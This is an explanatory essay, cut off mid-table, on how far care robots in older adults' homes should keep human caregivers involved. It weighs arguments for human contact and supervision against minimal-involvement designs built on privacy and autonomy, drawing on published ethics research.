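# Should AI care robots keep human caregivers in the loop? Human involvement in older adults' homes

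## What it means to keep a human in the loop of home care

A care robot is a machine with a body, sensors and software that helps an older person through physical assistance, monitoring, reminders or conversation. Researchers and companies have tried them in nursing homes and in private homes, where many older people would rather stay. Interest in care robots comes largely from the fact that populations are ageing and the number of available caregivers has not kept pace. As the software takes on more of the noticing and deciding, it matters more which tasks people should keep, and those who build, buy and study care robots disagree about that.

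Much of the disagreement is about what "human in the loop" means. Strictly, it means a design in which the system needs a person's input or approval before it acts. More loosely, it covers any lasting human role, from a nurse who confirms an alert to a daughter who phones on Sundays, so two people can both favour it but want quite different things.

### Kinds of care robot and what they do today

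Social robots help older adults by talking with them, prompting them and keeping them company. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) reviews several that recur in practice. Pepper, a humanoid robot, spent three months in a British residential home, where staff used it for about an hour a day, mostly with one resident at a time. How well it worked depended on how easily staff could adapt its activities. PARO, a robotic seal, can calm people with dementia and lift their mood if staff schedule sessions rather than leave it in a common room. ElliQ, a tabletop companion for private homes, starts short conversations and hands over to a phone or video call when needed. Reports from its deployments describe less loneliness. Social robots are still not widespread in older people's care, partly because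 users need a good deal of training first (*Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, 2026).

Physically assistive robots work on the body or on objects around it. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* (Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues, 2025) lists help with dressing, fetching items, reaching high shelves and clearing hazards from the floor. Most of this is still at the research stage. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) studies touch between older people and a humanoid robot that guides them as they walk. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that most robots now used in care homes do little or no handling of objects or people, and describe help with transfers, dressing and feeding as a future use. So if a robot detects a fall today, a person will very likely still have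 to come and do the lifting.

Remotely operated robots let someone interact with a resident from elsewhere. A typical one is temi, a screen on wheels that can drive itself to a resident for a family call or a check by a nurse. The person at the other end, called the remote operator, sees through the robot's sensors or controls its movements, so accepting this help can mean letting a stranger see inside the home.

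The remaining kind is a robot that works with cameras, microphones, radar, pressure mats, and contacts on doors and beds around the home. Wang, Tannou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Proactive and Ongoing Analysis and Management of Ethical Concerns* that these sensors can detect a fall or a slower change, such as a broken routine that may point to delirium, a sudden state of confusion. The sensors and the robot send their data to a small computer in the home, which passes on only a short message, such as "possible fall" with a time, a severity level and a reason. The robot can then drive over and ask what happened. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues advise starting with a few such events, including a missed medication prompt and a robot that has failed to return to its charger. Wang and colleagues were cautious about sensor-equipped homes in general, and judged most of the technology immature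 and the evidence that it works thin.

These kinds overlap. A single product may talk, carry a video call and react to a bed sensor.

### Why a private home differs from a care facility

Much of the field experience with Pepper, PARO and temi comes from residential facilities and applies only partly to private homes. A facility usually has staff on site, scheduled rounds and a written procedure for who responds to an alarm. A private home has none of these, and relatives, visiting care workers and community services come and go, often with long gaps between them. When a robot gets stuck in a facility, a trained nurse can push it back to its dock, but a household has to ring a helpline, find a handy neighbour or manage alone. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that relatives often end up doing the setup and troubleshooting.

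Private homes are also harder for robots to work in than care facilities. Floor plans, lighting and clutter vary from home to home and from week to week, and a television in the background can drown out speech. Speech recognition is less accurate with older voices in noisy homes, especially when the speech is hesitant or flat. So errors are likely, and they take more effort to sort out. A nurse in a facility can check a false fall alarm in two minutes, but someone may have to drive to a private home to do the same.

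Few paid caregivers are available to send to older adults' homes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an average of 5 long-term care workers per 100 people aged 65 and over across 31 member countries, a ratio that stayed the same between 2013 and 2023. Norway has 13.0 and Greece 0.2. Korea, Türkiye and Spain each gained more than one worker per 100 over the decade, while the ratio fell notably in the United States, Denmark, Estonia and Belgium. (An earlier OECD edition gave an average of 5.7 for 2021, but it covered 23 countries, so the difference does not show a decline.) The count includes nurses and personal carers in homes and in institutions other than hospitals. More than a third of them work part-time, so they provide fewer hours of care than the ratio suggests. Family caregivers, the relatives and friends who work without pay, provide most of the care. OECD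 figures for 25 countries show that about one in eight people aged 50 and over provides unpaid care.

### The woman of 84

An invented household makes the alternatives easier to compare. A woman of 84 with mild memory loss lives alone. Her daughter lives 200 km away and phones most evenings. A care worker visits twice a day for 30 minutes each time. A robot in the living room reminds the woman about pills and meals, watches for falls with the help of sensors in the other rooms, and talks with her. On an ordinary day she spends one hour with the care worker and the other 23 alone with the robot.

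The daughter's situation is common enough that there is a body of research on it. *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* looks at adults without siblings who care for a parent from afar, and at sensors that can send them live information about the parent's movements and vital signs. With this information, the daughter can know that her mother is up and about, but it does not mean that anyone is there with her.

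### Human contact and human supervision

Human contact is time an older person spends with another person, face to face or by call, valued as part of care or for its own sake. Human supervision is a person checking, approving or correcting what the AI system concludes or does. A care worker's visit provides both, which may be why people readily treat them as the same thing. For example, she might chat while she makes breakfast and also notice that the pill box is still full, although the robot has logged the morning dose as taken.

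Monitoring can keep an older person under human supervision without anyone visiting. In interviews for *Requirements for Unobtrusive Monitoring to Support Home-Based Dementia Care*, a 45-year-old man who helps care for an in-law feared that a busy home care agency would glance at its overview, see a quiet day and put off the visit until tomorrow. Somebody would still be reading the data, but nobody would visit that day. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the assistance that results when organisations automate mainly to save on staff as "technically continuous but socially thinner".

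In the same interviews, however, a dementia case manager described night shifts when she had to enter a client's house just to check that the client was in bed, which disturbed the client. Several care workers added that some clients want as few home visits as possible. For these clients, a bed sensor could maintain supervision while removing unwanted contact. Contact can also continue without supervision. For example, a daughter might phone for half an hour every evening but never look at what the robot has recorded.

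Felber, Tian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 156 articles in *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies* and arrived at a similar division under different names. They placed worries about losing human company under "human versus artificial relationships", a theme they found in 54 articles. They placed the fear that caregivers would leave responsibility to the technology and grow less vigilant under "responsibility", which they found in 25. Individual statements can be hard to assign to one theme or the other. Most of the older people in *The Lived Experience of Older Adults with Monitoring Technologies* wanted their devices connected to a care system with human caretakers. A nurse who answers alarms by telephone might satisfy that wish, or it might require someone who visits in person.

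### Three arrangements for supervision

People can supervise a robot to different degrees, which robotics researchers call levels of autonomy. Olatunji and colleagues describe a range from a robot under the user's manual control to one that acts with minimal or no human input. At intermediate levels, the robot either needs the user's explicit agreement before it carries out a suggestion, or announces what it is doing and proceeds unless the user objects. Home care needs a slightly wider version of this scale, because the supervisor may be the resident, a family caregiver, a care worker or a remote operator.

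In the tightest arrangement, which is the strict sense of "human in the loop", a person approves each action. Suppose the robot in the 84-year-old woman's home finds no sign of lunch by two o'clock. It suggests a message to her daughter and waits for the woman to agree. She stays in control but has to answer a great many questions, and because of her memory loss, she may insist she has eaten when she has not. The arrangement also fails badly after a fall, when she may be unable to answer and a robot that waits for approval would do nothing.

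A looser arrangement lets the robot act while a person watches and can intervene. The robot sends the message about lunch and says so aloud, and she or the care worker can stop it or correct it afterwards. Participants who discussed a mobile home robot called Stretch in *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments* leaned towards this arrangement. They wanted the robot to clean, recharge and scan for hazards on its own, but they also wanted to be able to overrule it. Watching the robot is the weak point, at least when someone outside the home has to do it. Ho (2020) points out in *Are we ready for artificial intelligence health monitoring in elder care?* that video monitoring depends on people following the feeds in real time, which takes a lot of labour and leaves room for distraction and error.

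In Ho's account, AI monitoring removes that labour by sending an alert when the estimated risk passes a preset threshold. This leads to the third arrangement, in which a person becomes involved only on escalation, when the system passes a situation to them. If only a suspected emergency triggers escalation, the design is one of emergency-only involvement. In the home of the 84-year-old woman, a sensor might register a sudden drop to the floor. The robot would drive over and ask whether she is all right. If it heard no clear answer, it would ask again and show the question on its screen, and if that also failed, it would call the care agency. This arrangement depends on detection, because if the sensors miss a fall, nobody will know until the next visit. It also depends on a threshold that somebody chose in advance, perhaps months earlier, when she was steadier on her feet.

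Participants in *Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care* wanted few notifications, ideally only for deviations from an older person's routine. This trigger is broader than emergency-only involvement, since a week of broken sleep is a deviation but not an emergency.

It also matters who the supervisor is. Respondents to the survey in *Conditional acceptance of emotion-recognition-enabled smart care devices* most wanted a device to respond to pain or discomfort, and they preferred a question to the user over automatic intervention. Here the human in the loop is the older person herself. A robot that asks the woman of 84 before every action therefore satisfies the strict definition, but it may still leave her alone between visits. The definition from the EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, refers to the active involvement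 of at least one human operator, but it does not specify how often that operator looks or whether the resident ever meets them.

### Four designs and two positions

Contact and supervision can each be kept or cut, which gives four designs. In the table, contact is "kept" if the current visits and calls continue, and "cut" if the robot replaces most of them. Supervision is "kept" if another person approves the robot's actions, or regularly watches it and can step in. It is "cut" if others get involved only in emergencies.

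| Design | Human contact | Human supervision | In the home of the woman of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with checking | Kept | Kept | The care worker comes twice a day and goes through the robot's log with her |
| Visits without checking | Kept | Cut | The care worker comes twice a day and ignores the robot, which calls someone only for a suspected fall |
| Checking from a distance | Cut | Kept | A nurse at the agency reads the data each morning and sends someone only when they look wrong |
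| Robot alone | Cut | Cut | Routine visits stop, and the robot calls someone only for a suspected fall |

Supporters of human involvement believe that designers should build care robots so that older people keep their time with other people, and that the hours a robot saves should go back into care. They also believe that a person should keep checking the AI's conclusions and be able to correct them.

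Under the minimal-involvement position, a robot should let an older person manage with as little help and intrusion from others as possible, which also reduces the demand on scarce care workers. People would step in only to interpret or respond to a suspected emergency.

The full versions of the two positions correspond to the first and last rows of the table, but few people need to accept all of either one. The manager of a home care agency might defend both daily visits but see no sense in paying anyone to read the robot's log. Her design is the second row, which combines the human-involvement position on contact with the minimal-involvement position on supervision. If the daughter knows that her mother resents strangers in the house, she might accept fewer visits, provided a nurse looks at the data every morning. Her design is the third row, since she agrees fully with the human-involvement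 position on supervision but rejects it on contact.

The same distinction applies to the evidence. A trial in which regular visits relieve loneliness doesn't support having someone approve each pill reminder, and fall detectors' mistakes in a test aren't a reason for longer visits.

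## Arguments for protecting human contact

*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), by a philosopher and an aged-care consultant, makes an early and much-cited case against leaving older people's care to robots. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that older people have social and emotional needs in almost every task of their care, and that robots cannot meet these needs. They predict that care providers, who are short of money, will use robots to cut the hours that staff spend with older people. They conclude from these claims that robots will leave most of the people they serve worse off. Separately, they argue that it is wrong to give someone simulated company in place of real company, even if she enjoys it.

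### Company during ordinary tasks

Many frail older people have regular contact only with the people who lift, wash, dress or feed them, or clean their rooms. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that, at home, a cleaner's company matters at least as much as the cleaning. They cite Australian statistics from 1999 in which older people who lived alone spent over 79% of their waking time by themselves. A robot vacuum cleaner could therefore clean perfectly and still deprive its owner of company they looked forward to.

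An older person can also tell a human cleaner where the armchair should go or which ornaments to leave alone, and have another person take her wishes seriously. Sparrow and Sparrow think that this recognition is part of what makes such small decisions feel like her own. A robot might move the armchair exactly as she asked, but it could not give her that recognition. They therefore doubt the common claim that robots make older people more independent.

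*Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) collects evidence that losing company damages health. A study of 2,513 Japanese-American men linked a decline in social engagement between midlife and old age to a higher risk of dementia. A five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago found that the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. In one experiment, men reacted less strongly to a stressful test when their best friend was with them. The dementia findings are correlations, and some people may have withdrawn because their memory was already failing. These findings are a reason to worry about isolation, but they don't show how much a half-hour visit from a care worker helps.

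### How saved labour becomes fewer hours

When a robot saves labour, a care provider can keep the same staff for the same number of people, who then get the robot's help as well as the attention they had before. Sparrow and Sparrow find this hard to object to. The provider can instead give each worker more people to look after, but then each person receiving care gets less human contact.

They expect providers to choose the second option, whatever the designers intended. In Australian facilities for people with high care needs, staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs, and providers had few ways to raise their income. Publicly funded home care programmes already strictly limited the hours of help each person received. They argue that this pressure will lead many managers to cut staffing to the minimum that keeps them in business.

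This prediction is based on budgets, and only staffing data from places with robots can confirm or refute it. Sparrow and Sparrow call it a strong suspicion. It is in some tension with their doubt that robots will save money, since care workers earn so little that robots would have to become much cheaper to compete with them. If a robot costs more than a care worker, employers can't save money by using it to replace her hours. The prediction therefore seems most plausible for cheaper devices, such as sensors and talking companions, or if robot prices fall.

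### Capability and authenticity

The claim that robots cannot meet social needs is partly about what robots can do and partly about what they are. In 2006, Sparrow and Sparrow wrote that no existing robot could simulate emotion well enough to interest a normal adult for more than a few hours. They suspected that many of Sony's AIBO robot dogs were already lying in cupboards. Experience at the time partly supported their view. Sharkey and Sharkey retell a news report about a Japanese care home where residents enjoyed a talking robot for about a month and then lost interest. By the time of the report, the robot had spent most of the previous two years alone in a corner.

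Conversational AI has weakened this part of the argument. A robot that runs on a large language model can talk about almost any subject for as long as the user likes, and the reports on ElliQ are encouraging. It is no longer safe to assume that an older person will tire of a robot within days. But Sparrow and Sparrow had more than conversation in mind. They point out that people who care for someone also take her hand, stroke her brow or cry with her. Even to imitate this, a robot would need a body as expressive as a human one, which a tabletop device like ElliQ lacks.

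They also describe a dilemma for designers. Friends and pets are absorbing partly because they have needs of their own, which can be inconvenient. A robot that makes no demands will seem like a thing, but one that makes demands and that its owner cannot switch off loses the convenience people buy it for. Better software may produce a convincing compromise, but the robot's needs would still be simulated.

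The authenticity claim is about whether the robot's affection is real, so better performance does not answer it. Most people want real friends and real care, and would not settle for falsely believing they have them. Sparrow and Sparrow support this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that supplies convincing experiences of a better life. Most people would refuse to swap their real life for it, which suggests that they value more than how things feel. If an older person is happy because she thinks the robot is fond of her, she is mistaken about something that matters to her, and on this view she is no better off. Sparrow and Sparrow add that anyone who gives her the robot to make her happy in this way is manipulating her. They accept that the objection would no longer apply if robots became capable of real affection, but consider this highly unlikely.

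The deception objection is weakest when older people know that a robot pet isn't real. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest that they may go along with it anyway and enjoy it as people enjoy a play. They mention research in which children still saw two robots as possible friends after the researchers showed them the machinery. Some benefits don't depend on beliefs about the robot. One 84-year-old man talked much more to his children after an AIBO arrived, because it gave them a shared topic.

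Sparrow and Sparrow anticipated some of this. They write that a person who understands what the robot is may still find it amusing, much as she might enjoy an interesting view from her window, but that it would be a poor substitute for human contact. This concession narrows their objection considerably, since there is nothing unethical about giving someone an interesting view. Their remaining objections are to robots that mislead people and to using any robot as a substitute for human company.

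While her memory loss is mild, the 84-year-old woman may know that the robot is a machine and play along. If her memory gets worse, she may start to believe the pretence, even though the robot hasn't changed, without anyone noticing when it happened.

### Reduced contact among six concerns

Sharkey and Sharkey list the loss of human contact first among six concerns. The others are that older people may feel treated as objects and lose control over their lives, that they may lose privacy, that robots may restrict their liberty, that robot companions may deceive or infantilise them, and that it is unclear when older people should be allowed to control robots. Reduced contact is the only concern they raise about all three uses of robots they consider: physical assistance, monitoring and companionship.

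When a robot takes over physical assistance, the older person loses the contact that came with it. A person who feeds someone has to watch her, wait for her and respond to her, and an automatic spoon, though convenient, removes the occasion for this. Monitoring can reduce contact less directly. A son who can steer a robot around his mother's flat and see that she is up may be less likely to visit. A companion robot can have the same effect by easing the family's conscience. "Granny and the Robots" gives the example of relatives telling each other, "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to".

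The last two examples extend the cost-pressure argument to people who have no financial reason to reduce contact. An agency might cut visits to save money, but a loving relative might also visit less because the robot has made her less worried, and staffing rules would not prevent that.

Their remaining concerns are mostly about how robots treat people. A robot that lifts an older woman without consulting her may make her feel like an object, and a remote operator could look around her flat before she is dressed. If a robot is allowed to stop her from climbing on a chair, it is not obvious why it should not also be allowed to take fattening food away from her. If she controls the robot instead, someone has to decide what it should do when she gives a dangerous order and who is responsible for any injury.

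Sharkey and Sharkey weigh these concerns against the failings of human care. They quote a woman who visited her husband in hospital and found him almost in tears because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. The nurse told her not to worry, as the staff would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that took him to the toilet when he asked would have spared him this. Sharkey and Sharkey also expect that some robots could increase human contact by taking people to places where they can meet others or by letting distant relatives call.

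One of their examples of a good balance involves no robot. Engineers fitted out a flat for a man with dementia after long consultation with his daughter and care workers. If he went near the front door at night, a recording of his daughter's voice encouraged him to go back to bed, and the system alerted staff only if he left anyway. He slept better and his continence improved. This is a single case, and tailoring the system to him took a great deal of work.

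Sharkey and Sharkey conclude that the danger lies in how people use robots, and that a ban would sacrifice too many benefits. They propose guidelines, and ideally laws, limiting how long a person may be left with a robot without human company. They also suggest that a robot could track its owner's human contact and alert carers when there is too little. They do not say how much is too little or how to weigh an hour of company against, say, a safer night, so two people could accept all six concerns and all the benefits and still disagree about a particular robot.

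### Care as a relationship

Much of the argument so far treats contact as something that comes along with care. Care ethicists, who build on the work of feminist philosophers such as Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings, regard the relationship as part of the care itself. Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, use the version by the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides good care into four phases and attaches a moral quality to each:

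- **Attentiveness:** someone notices what the person really needs.
- **Responsibility:** someone takes it on themselves to meet the need.
- **Competence:** the work is good enough to meet it.
- **Responsiveness:** the caregiver finds out how the person has received the care, and whether her needs have changed.

Reminding older adults to take their pills is a small part of helping them with medication, and probably the easiest to automate. A robot's reminder counts as a completed task once an 84-year-old woman says she has taken her pills. A care worker who finds the box still full might ask why, learn that the pills make her feel sick, ring the doctor, and check the next day whether a different pill has helped.

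The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe turned Tronto's scheme into a method for designing care robots. Designers describe the setting, the care practice, the people involved and the type of robot, then ask how the robot would strengthen or weaken each moral quality. She replaces responsiveness with reciprocity, to stress that caregiver and recipient respond to each other. Yuan and colleagues applied the framework to 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential care. They found that robots could help with care, but provided less attentive care than human caregivers and sometimes burdened staff or restricted their ability to care well. Their review did not cover private homes.

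Care ethics does not always favour the human caregiver. A care worker who rushes through a visit fails on attentiveness and responsiveness. Tronto's demand for competence also means that kind intentions are not enough when there is no time or money to act on them. But a robot's speed and reliability count only towards competence, and someone still has to find out whether the help was right for the person. Unlike the argument from loneliness, this gives care ethicists a reason to want some human supervision as well as contact.

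### Dignity and the tasks a robot might take over

In *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021) argue that even if company can be part of any task, robots should still do some tasks, because people would rather have no company for them. They focus on "social dignity", which depends on how others treat us, rather than the dignity that every human being has regardless of treatment. Social dignity has two parts. Dignity-of-self is a person's self-respect, and dignity-in-relation is the respect that others show her.

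Most adults have learned to use the toilet, wash and dress in private, so needing another person's help with these things may hurt their self-respect, even if the helper is kind. They may feel less exposed with a machine, which is more like a tool. Felber and colleagues therefore argue that robots may take over this kind of help, and that this would be desirable. They would leave cooking and eating, hair grooming and medical examinations mostly to people, because human contact is an important part of those activities. They also recommend that the machine not look human, since people feel more observed by one that does.

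The proposal is useful because it names specific tasks, which most of the ethical literature does not. Felber and colleagues argue that the usual concepts are too flexible to identify them. Well-being, for instance, might justify keeping a dying person permanently and happily drugged, and autonomy gives little guidance for someone whose dementia prevents her from expressing a choice.

However, their concept is more flexible than the list suggests. They say that a robot that brings dinner to a person with dementia and waits patiently could serve her dignity better than a nurse who hurries her, even though meals are on the list of things to keep human. The quality of the available human help seems to matter as much as the type of task. Machines for the intimate tasks do not exist yet, and using them would probably require cognitive abilities that many care recipients have lost.

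Felber and colleagues themselves raise the most serious difficulty. If washing, dressing and toileting are the only human care a person receives, giving these tasks to a robot would isolate her further, even if they are otherwise good tasks to delegate, because they may be the only reason anyone visits.

### How common these arguments are

*Artificial intelligence for good health* (Murphy, Di Ruggiero and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 publications on the ethics of health AI up to 2018 and found that 48 discussed care robots, more than any other application. The most complete overview of the arguments is *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 248 publications and distinguished 60 broad ethical aspects. Its remarks about how often each argument appears allow only a rough comparison, because it did not count the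 publications making each one and, after the first 100, mainly looked for new points.

| Argument | How Leineweber and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|
| Robots reduce social interaction and worsen loneliness | A frequent criticism |
| Robots deceive people about what they are | A frequent topic, with no agreement on whether health gains can justify it |
| Robots can complete tasks but cannot care as people do | The majority opinion |
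| Caring less for others makes people worse at compassion | Less frequent |
| Robots can help provide care when staff are short | A frequent argument in favour |

The third row relies on a distinction by the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn. Goal-oriented care aims at a result, such as bringing someone her glasses, and practice-oriented care also includes the social and empathic side of helping her. People who hold the practice-oriented view will probably reject robots as caregivers, while those who look only at the result may have no objection. Leineweber and colleagues complain that authors often don't state their idea of good care, so some disagreements that appear to be about robots may be about what good care is.

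How often an argument appears is a poor measure of its strength. Leineweber and colleagues warn that much of this literature consists of hopes and fears without sufficient evidence. They ran their search in February and March 2023, so their sample can include very little experience with robots that run on large language models.

### Replies and answers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many older people had no human alternative to a robot. The philosopher Nancy Jecker argued, in a passage that Leineweber and colleagues quote, that sociable robots then provide companionship where it is lacking and take none away. Most OECD countries have so few care workers per older person that many people could be in this position without a pandemic.

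Sparrow and Sparrow answer that "a robot or nobody" misrepresents the choice, because society could pay for more human care, offer shorter human visits, or change its spending priorities. They propose testing robots by deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of older people would hear from roboticists and critics, discuss the options at length and then vote. They expect the group would reject most of the proposed uses. Sharkey and Sharkey add that being better than nothing proves little, since even a prisoner in solitary confinement might be glad of a robot.

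Who is right depends largely on who is choosing. A government can train and pay more care workers, so it should not treat the shortage as unavoidable. A daughter who lives 200 km away cannot do this, and it would be odd to tell her that her mother must sit alone on principle until the government acts. Jecker's reply therefore seems sound for hours when nobody would have come anyway, but it does not support cancelling existing visits. These two cases are hard to keep separate over time, because an agency may start to count the robot as cover and stop sending anyone.

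Another reply is that robots could do the routine work and leave care workers more time to talk. Sparrow and Sparrow acknowledge that many researchers sincerely hope for this, but call the hope naive for the financial reasons above. Leineweber and colleagues object that social robots exist to talk with people, so they would take over some of the conversation they are supposed to free up time for. The examples that authors give, such as carrying things, lifting people and disinfecting door handles, do not require a social robot.

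The reply is more convincing for machines that don't talk. Sparrow and Sparrow themselves accept robots that help staff lift people or carry trays, as long as staff numbers and hours don't fall. The two sides agree about the ethics of using these robots but disagree about whether anyone can make providers keep to that condition.

Finally, human contact seems to have little value in some tasks, such as bed checks that disturb people at night. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that machine monitoring may be good where visits would be intrusive. Sharkey and Sharkey think some older people might prefer a robot's help with bathing or toileting, while others would rather be fed by a person than feed themselves with a machine. Sorell and Draper, who rank autonomy first among the values a care robot should serve, would give such preferences even more weight.

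Defenders of human contact can accept all this and still worry about the combined effect of replacing many tasks. Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, observe that nobody employs home helpers as companions, so their company is a side effect of the job. They want it recognised as one of the functions of home help before robots come into wide use. Otherwise, robots could take over each task for a good reason until no human helper visits at all.

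### The two daily visits

According to a British charity's 2008 report, cited by Sharkey and Sharkey, 17% of older people in the UK had contact with family, friends and neighbours less than once a week. For them, a visiting care worker may be the only company they have that day.

Suppose a care worker visits an older woman for 30 minutes each morning. The care worker spends ten minutes on washing and dressing, ten on breakfast and pills, and ten on tidying up, and the two talk throughout. A robot then takes over the pill reminders, which saves the care worker five minutes. If the agency shortens the visit to 25 minutes, every task still gets done, but the woman loses a sixth of her morning company. If the visit stays at 30 minutes, the care worker can sit down with her over breakfast. The arguments for contact therefore favour protecting the length of the visit more than the tasks that fill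 it.

The same is true of the social dignity proposal. If a machine could one day wash and dress her, she might well be glad of the privacy, but it would also remove a third of the reason for the morning visit. Felber and colleagues would want the care worker to spend those ten minutes on breakfast instead, but that requires an agency that pays for time rather than completed tasks.

A limit on time alone with a robot, as Sharkey and Sharkey suggest, would not give more company to a woman who already spent 23 hours a day alone before the robot came. Taking the robot away would satisfy the limit and leave her alone for the same hours. A guaranteed minimum of human contact would come closer to what Sharkey and Sharkey want. During the 23 hours, the objection to deception applies mainly to how the robot talks. For example, it can chat about the garden without telling her that it missed her.

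She may also say she would rather not have the evening visit. Sparrow and Sparrow's own test is what older people choose when they understand the robot and have real alternatives. If someone has offered her a different care worker, a later time or a volunteer who comes to play cards, and she still prefers the robot, it is hard to see why the agency should insist on the visit. But the person who asks her should not be the one who saves money if she gives up the visit.

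## Arguments for keeping human involvement to a minimum

The case for minimal involvement combines arguments that people usually make separately. Engineers who design home cameras want to keep other people from watching residents, and philosophers who put autonomy first want older people to decide who visits and who learns what about them. Others point to the embarrassment of intimate care, the wish to spare relatives, or the shortage of care workers. None of these arguments alone shows that people should stay away until there is an emergency, and most people who make them do not go that far.

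The proposal closest to the full position is about monitoring. Armbrust, Mehdi and colleagues (2011), in *Using an autonomous robot to maintain privacy in assistive environments*, suggested that one autonomous robot replace all the human-controlled monitoring devices in a home. According to a summary by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Network-Based Embarrassing Situation Detection under Camera for Social Robot*, the robot would not store the resident's daily schedule or its camera images, and would send information to a caregiver only in an emergency. The proposal limits human supervision to emergencies, but a family could adopt it and still visit every day.

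### Being seen by a person

A person who looks through a home camera can recognise the resident, remember what she was doing and tell someone else. Software in the home can check the same images for a fall, delete them at once and send out only an alert, which means that far fewer people learn anything about her. *Visual Privacy by Context* (Padilla-López, Chaaraoui and colleagues, 2015) describes a camera system designed on this principle. Its software recognises events inside the house, and the system sends video out only when someone needs to look, first altering it as the resident has chosen.

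Being watched can be unpleasant even if the watcher means well. Yang and colleagues note that people sing wildly or dance at home when they think they are alone, and stop in shame when they realize someone can see them. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, add that privacy also lets people find out what they can no longer do and plan around it. An older man might discover that he cannot get out of the bath without a rail, and fit one before his family hears about it.

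Whether a machine exposes a resident less than a human watcher depends on what it does with its data. A care worker is in the home for an hour a day, but a robot is there all day. Yang and colleagues warn that attackers can break into cameras with remote access. Wang and colleagues warn that people with cognitive impairments may not know what a system collects or who can see it. The privacy argument therefore holds for a machine that processes images locally and deletes them, but not for one that sends everything to a company's servers.

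People don't reliably sense how much they are being watched. *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors* unexpectedly found that older adults did more to protect their privacy when a camera monitored them than when a robot did. Robots may feel less intrusive, even though most of them also carry cameras.

The embarrassment argument applies mainly to washing, dressing and using the toilet, the tasks that machines would do under the social dignity proposal. Yang and colleagues built a robot that turns its camera away at such moments and saves only a short text note. The robot has to recognise whether the resident is showering, sleeping undressed, using the toilet or dressing. In test images with people and rooms that were new to it, it recognised dressing 90% of the time and the other three 85%. While turned away, the camera would also miss a fall in the shower, so bathrooms would need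 another kind of sensor, such as a pressure mat.

### Autonomy ahead of safety and company

Sorell and Draper give the fullest philosophical support for leaving decisions to the older person. They worked on ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a robot called Care-O-bot for older people living at home. (They doubted that such an expensive robot was the right form of help and expected a mixture of simpler devices to do better.) They start from the premise that an older person is as much an adult as a younger one. If a middle-aged man depends on his daughter for meals and laundry, that does not give her a say in whom he sees. They argue that the same should hold when he is 80, unless age has made him less able to run his own life. Stiff joints and some forgetfulness are not enough to show that he is less able.

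They name six values that a robot's design should promote:

- autonomy, or setting one's own goals and choosing the means
- independence, or carrying out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources
- enablement, or having access to the means
- safety, or being able to avoid pain and harm
- privacy, or pursuing one's goals unobserved
- social connectedness, or regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet.

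When these values conflict, autonomy should normally take priority. A woman who would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame should be able to turn off the robot's reminders to use it. If a bath overflows, the robot may shut off the water, but it should then ask her, not an outsider, what to do next. A sensor that detects untaken pills should alert her, and she can decide whether to take them. She may even decide what counts as an emergency, so a fall need not be treated as one if she feels that she can cope.

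The ranking has exceptions. The robot should refuse an order to drop its user off a balcony, since it can't tell whether she is thinking clearly. It may sometimes have to report a fall against her wishes. Sorell and Draper think obeying her in these cases would threaten her life or health. They want the threshold for such exceptions to be high, because cautious safety rules could otherwise leave her with little to decide.

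This is a strong argument against supervision that the older person has not agreed to, but a much weaker one against company. Sorell and Draper include social connectedness among their values and insist only that she should choose the people. They observe that some people use others' social connections to meddle.

### Sparing relatives and stretching staff

Many people like the idea of asking less of their families. *Shapes of You?* (Offermann, Wilkowska and colleagues, 2023) reports a German online survey of 161 adults about the benefits of a home camera system for older people. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated relieving relatives of care at 4.11 on average. Their mean age was 47, so many were imagining their own old age.

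A robot that eases the burden on relatives may not respect the older person's autonomy. Sorell and Draper imagine an older woman who uses technology to arrange private visits from a much younger admirer, whom her family suspects of wanting her money. The technology serves her well but gives her family more to worry about, and it would have to report on her to reassure them. Relatives who want less work may therefore ask for the opposite design from those who want less worry.

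A simpler argument is that minimal human involvement saves staff time. Where care workers are scarce, an hour spent checking on someone who is fine leaves less time for someone else. According to Robohub, a robotics website, more autonomous robots would relieve the burden of care more efficiently. Involving caregivers only in emergencies takes the least staff time of any arrangement, provided that most alarms are real.

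### Visual privacy by context

Even in an emergency-only design, somebody has to judge whether an alarm is real, and they usually need to see something to do so. Padilla-López and colleagues propose that the resident decide in advance how much each viewer may see in each situation.

If the software detects a fall, it raises an alarm, either inside the home or with a relative, a telecare centre or the emergency services. When a viewer whom the resident has authorised opens the video, the system first checks who is looking, how close they are to the resident, whether she is dressed, which room she is in, and what she is doing or what has happened to her. It then applies whichever of five levels she chose for that combination. The levels use eight different ways of showing a person.

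| Level | What the viewer sees | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No protection | The original video | Everything |
| 2. Appearance partly protected | A blurred, pixelated or embossed figure | Blurring and pixelation keep some colour; embossing removes colour but keeps texture |
| 3. Appearance highly protected | A filled-in silhouette | Body shape and height, which may be enough for relatives to recognise her |
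| 4. Appearance fully protected | A stick-like skeleton or a 3D avatar that copies her movements | Posture and movement |
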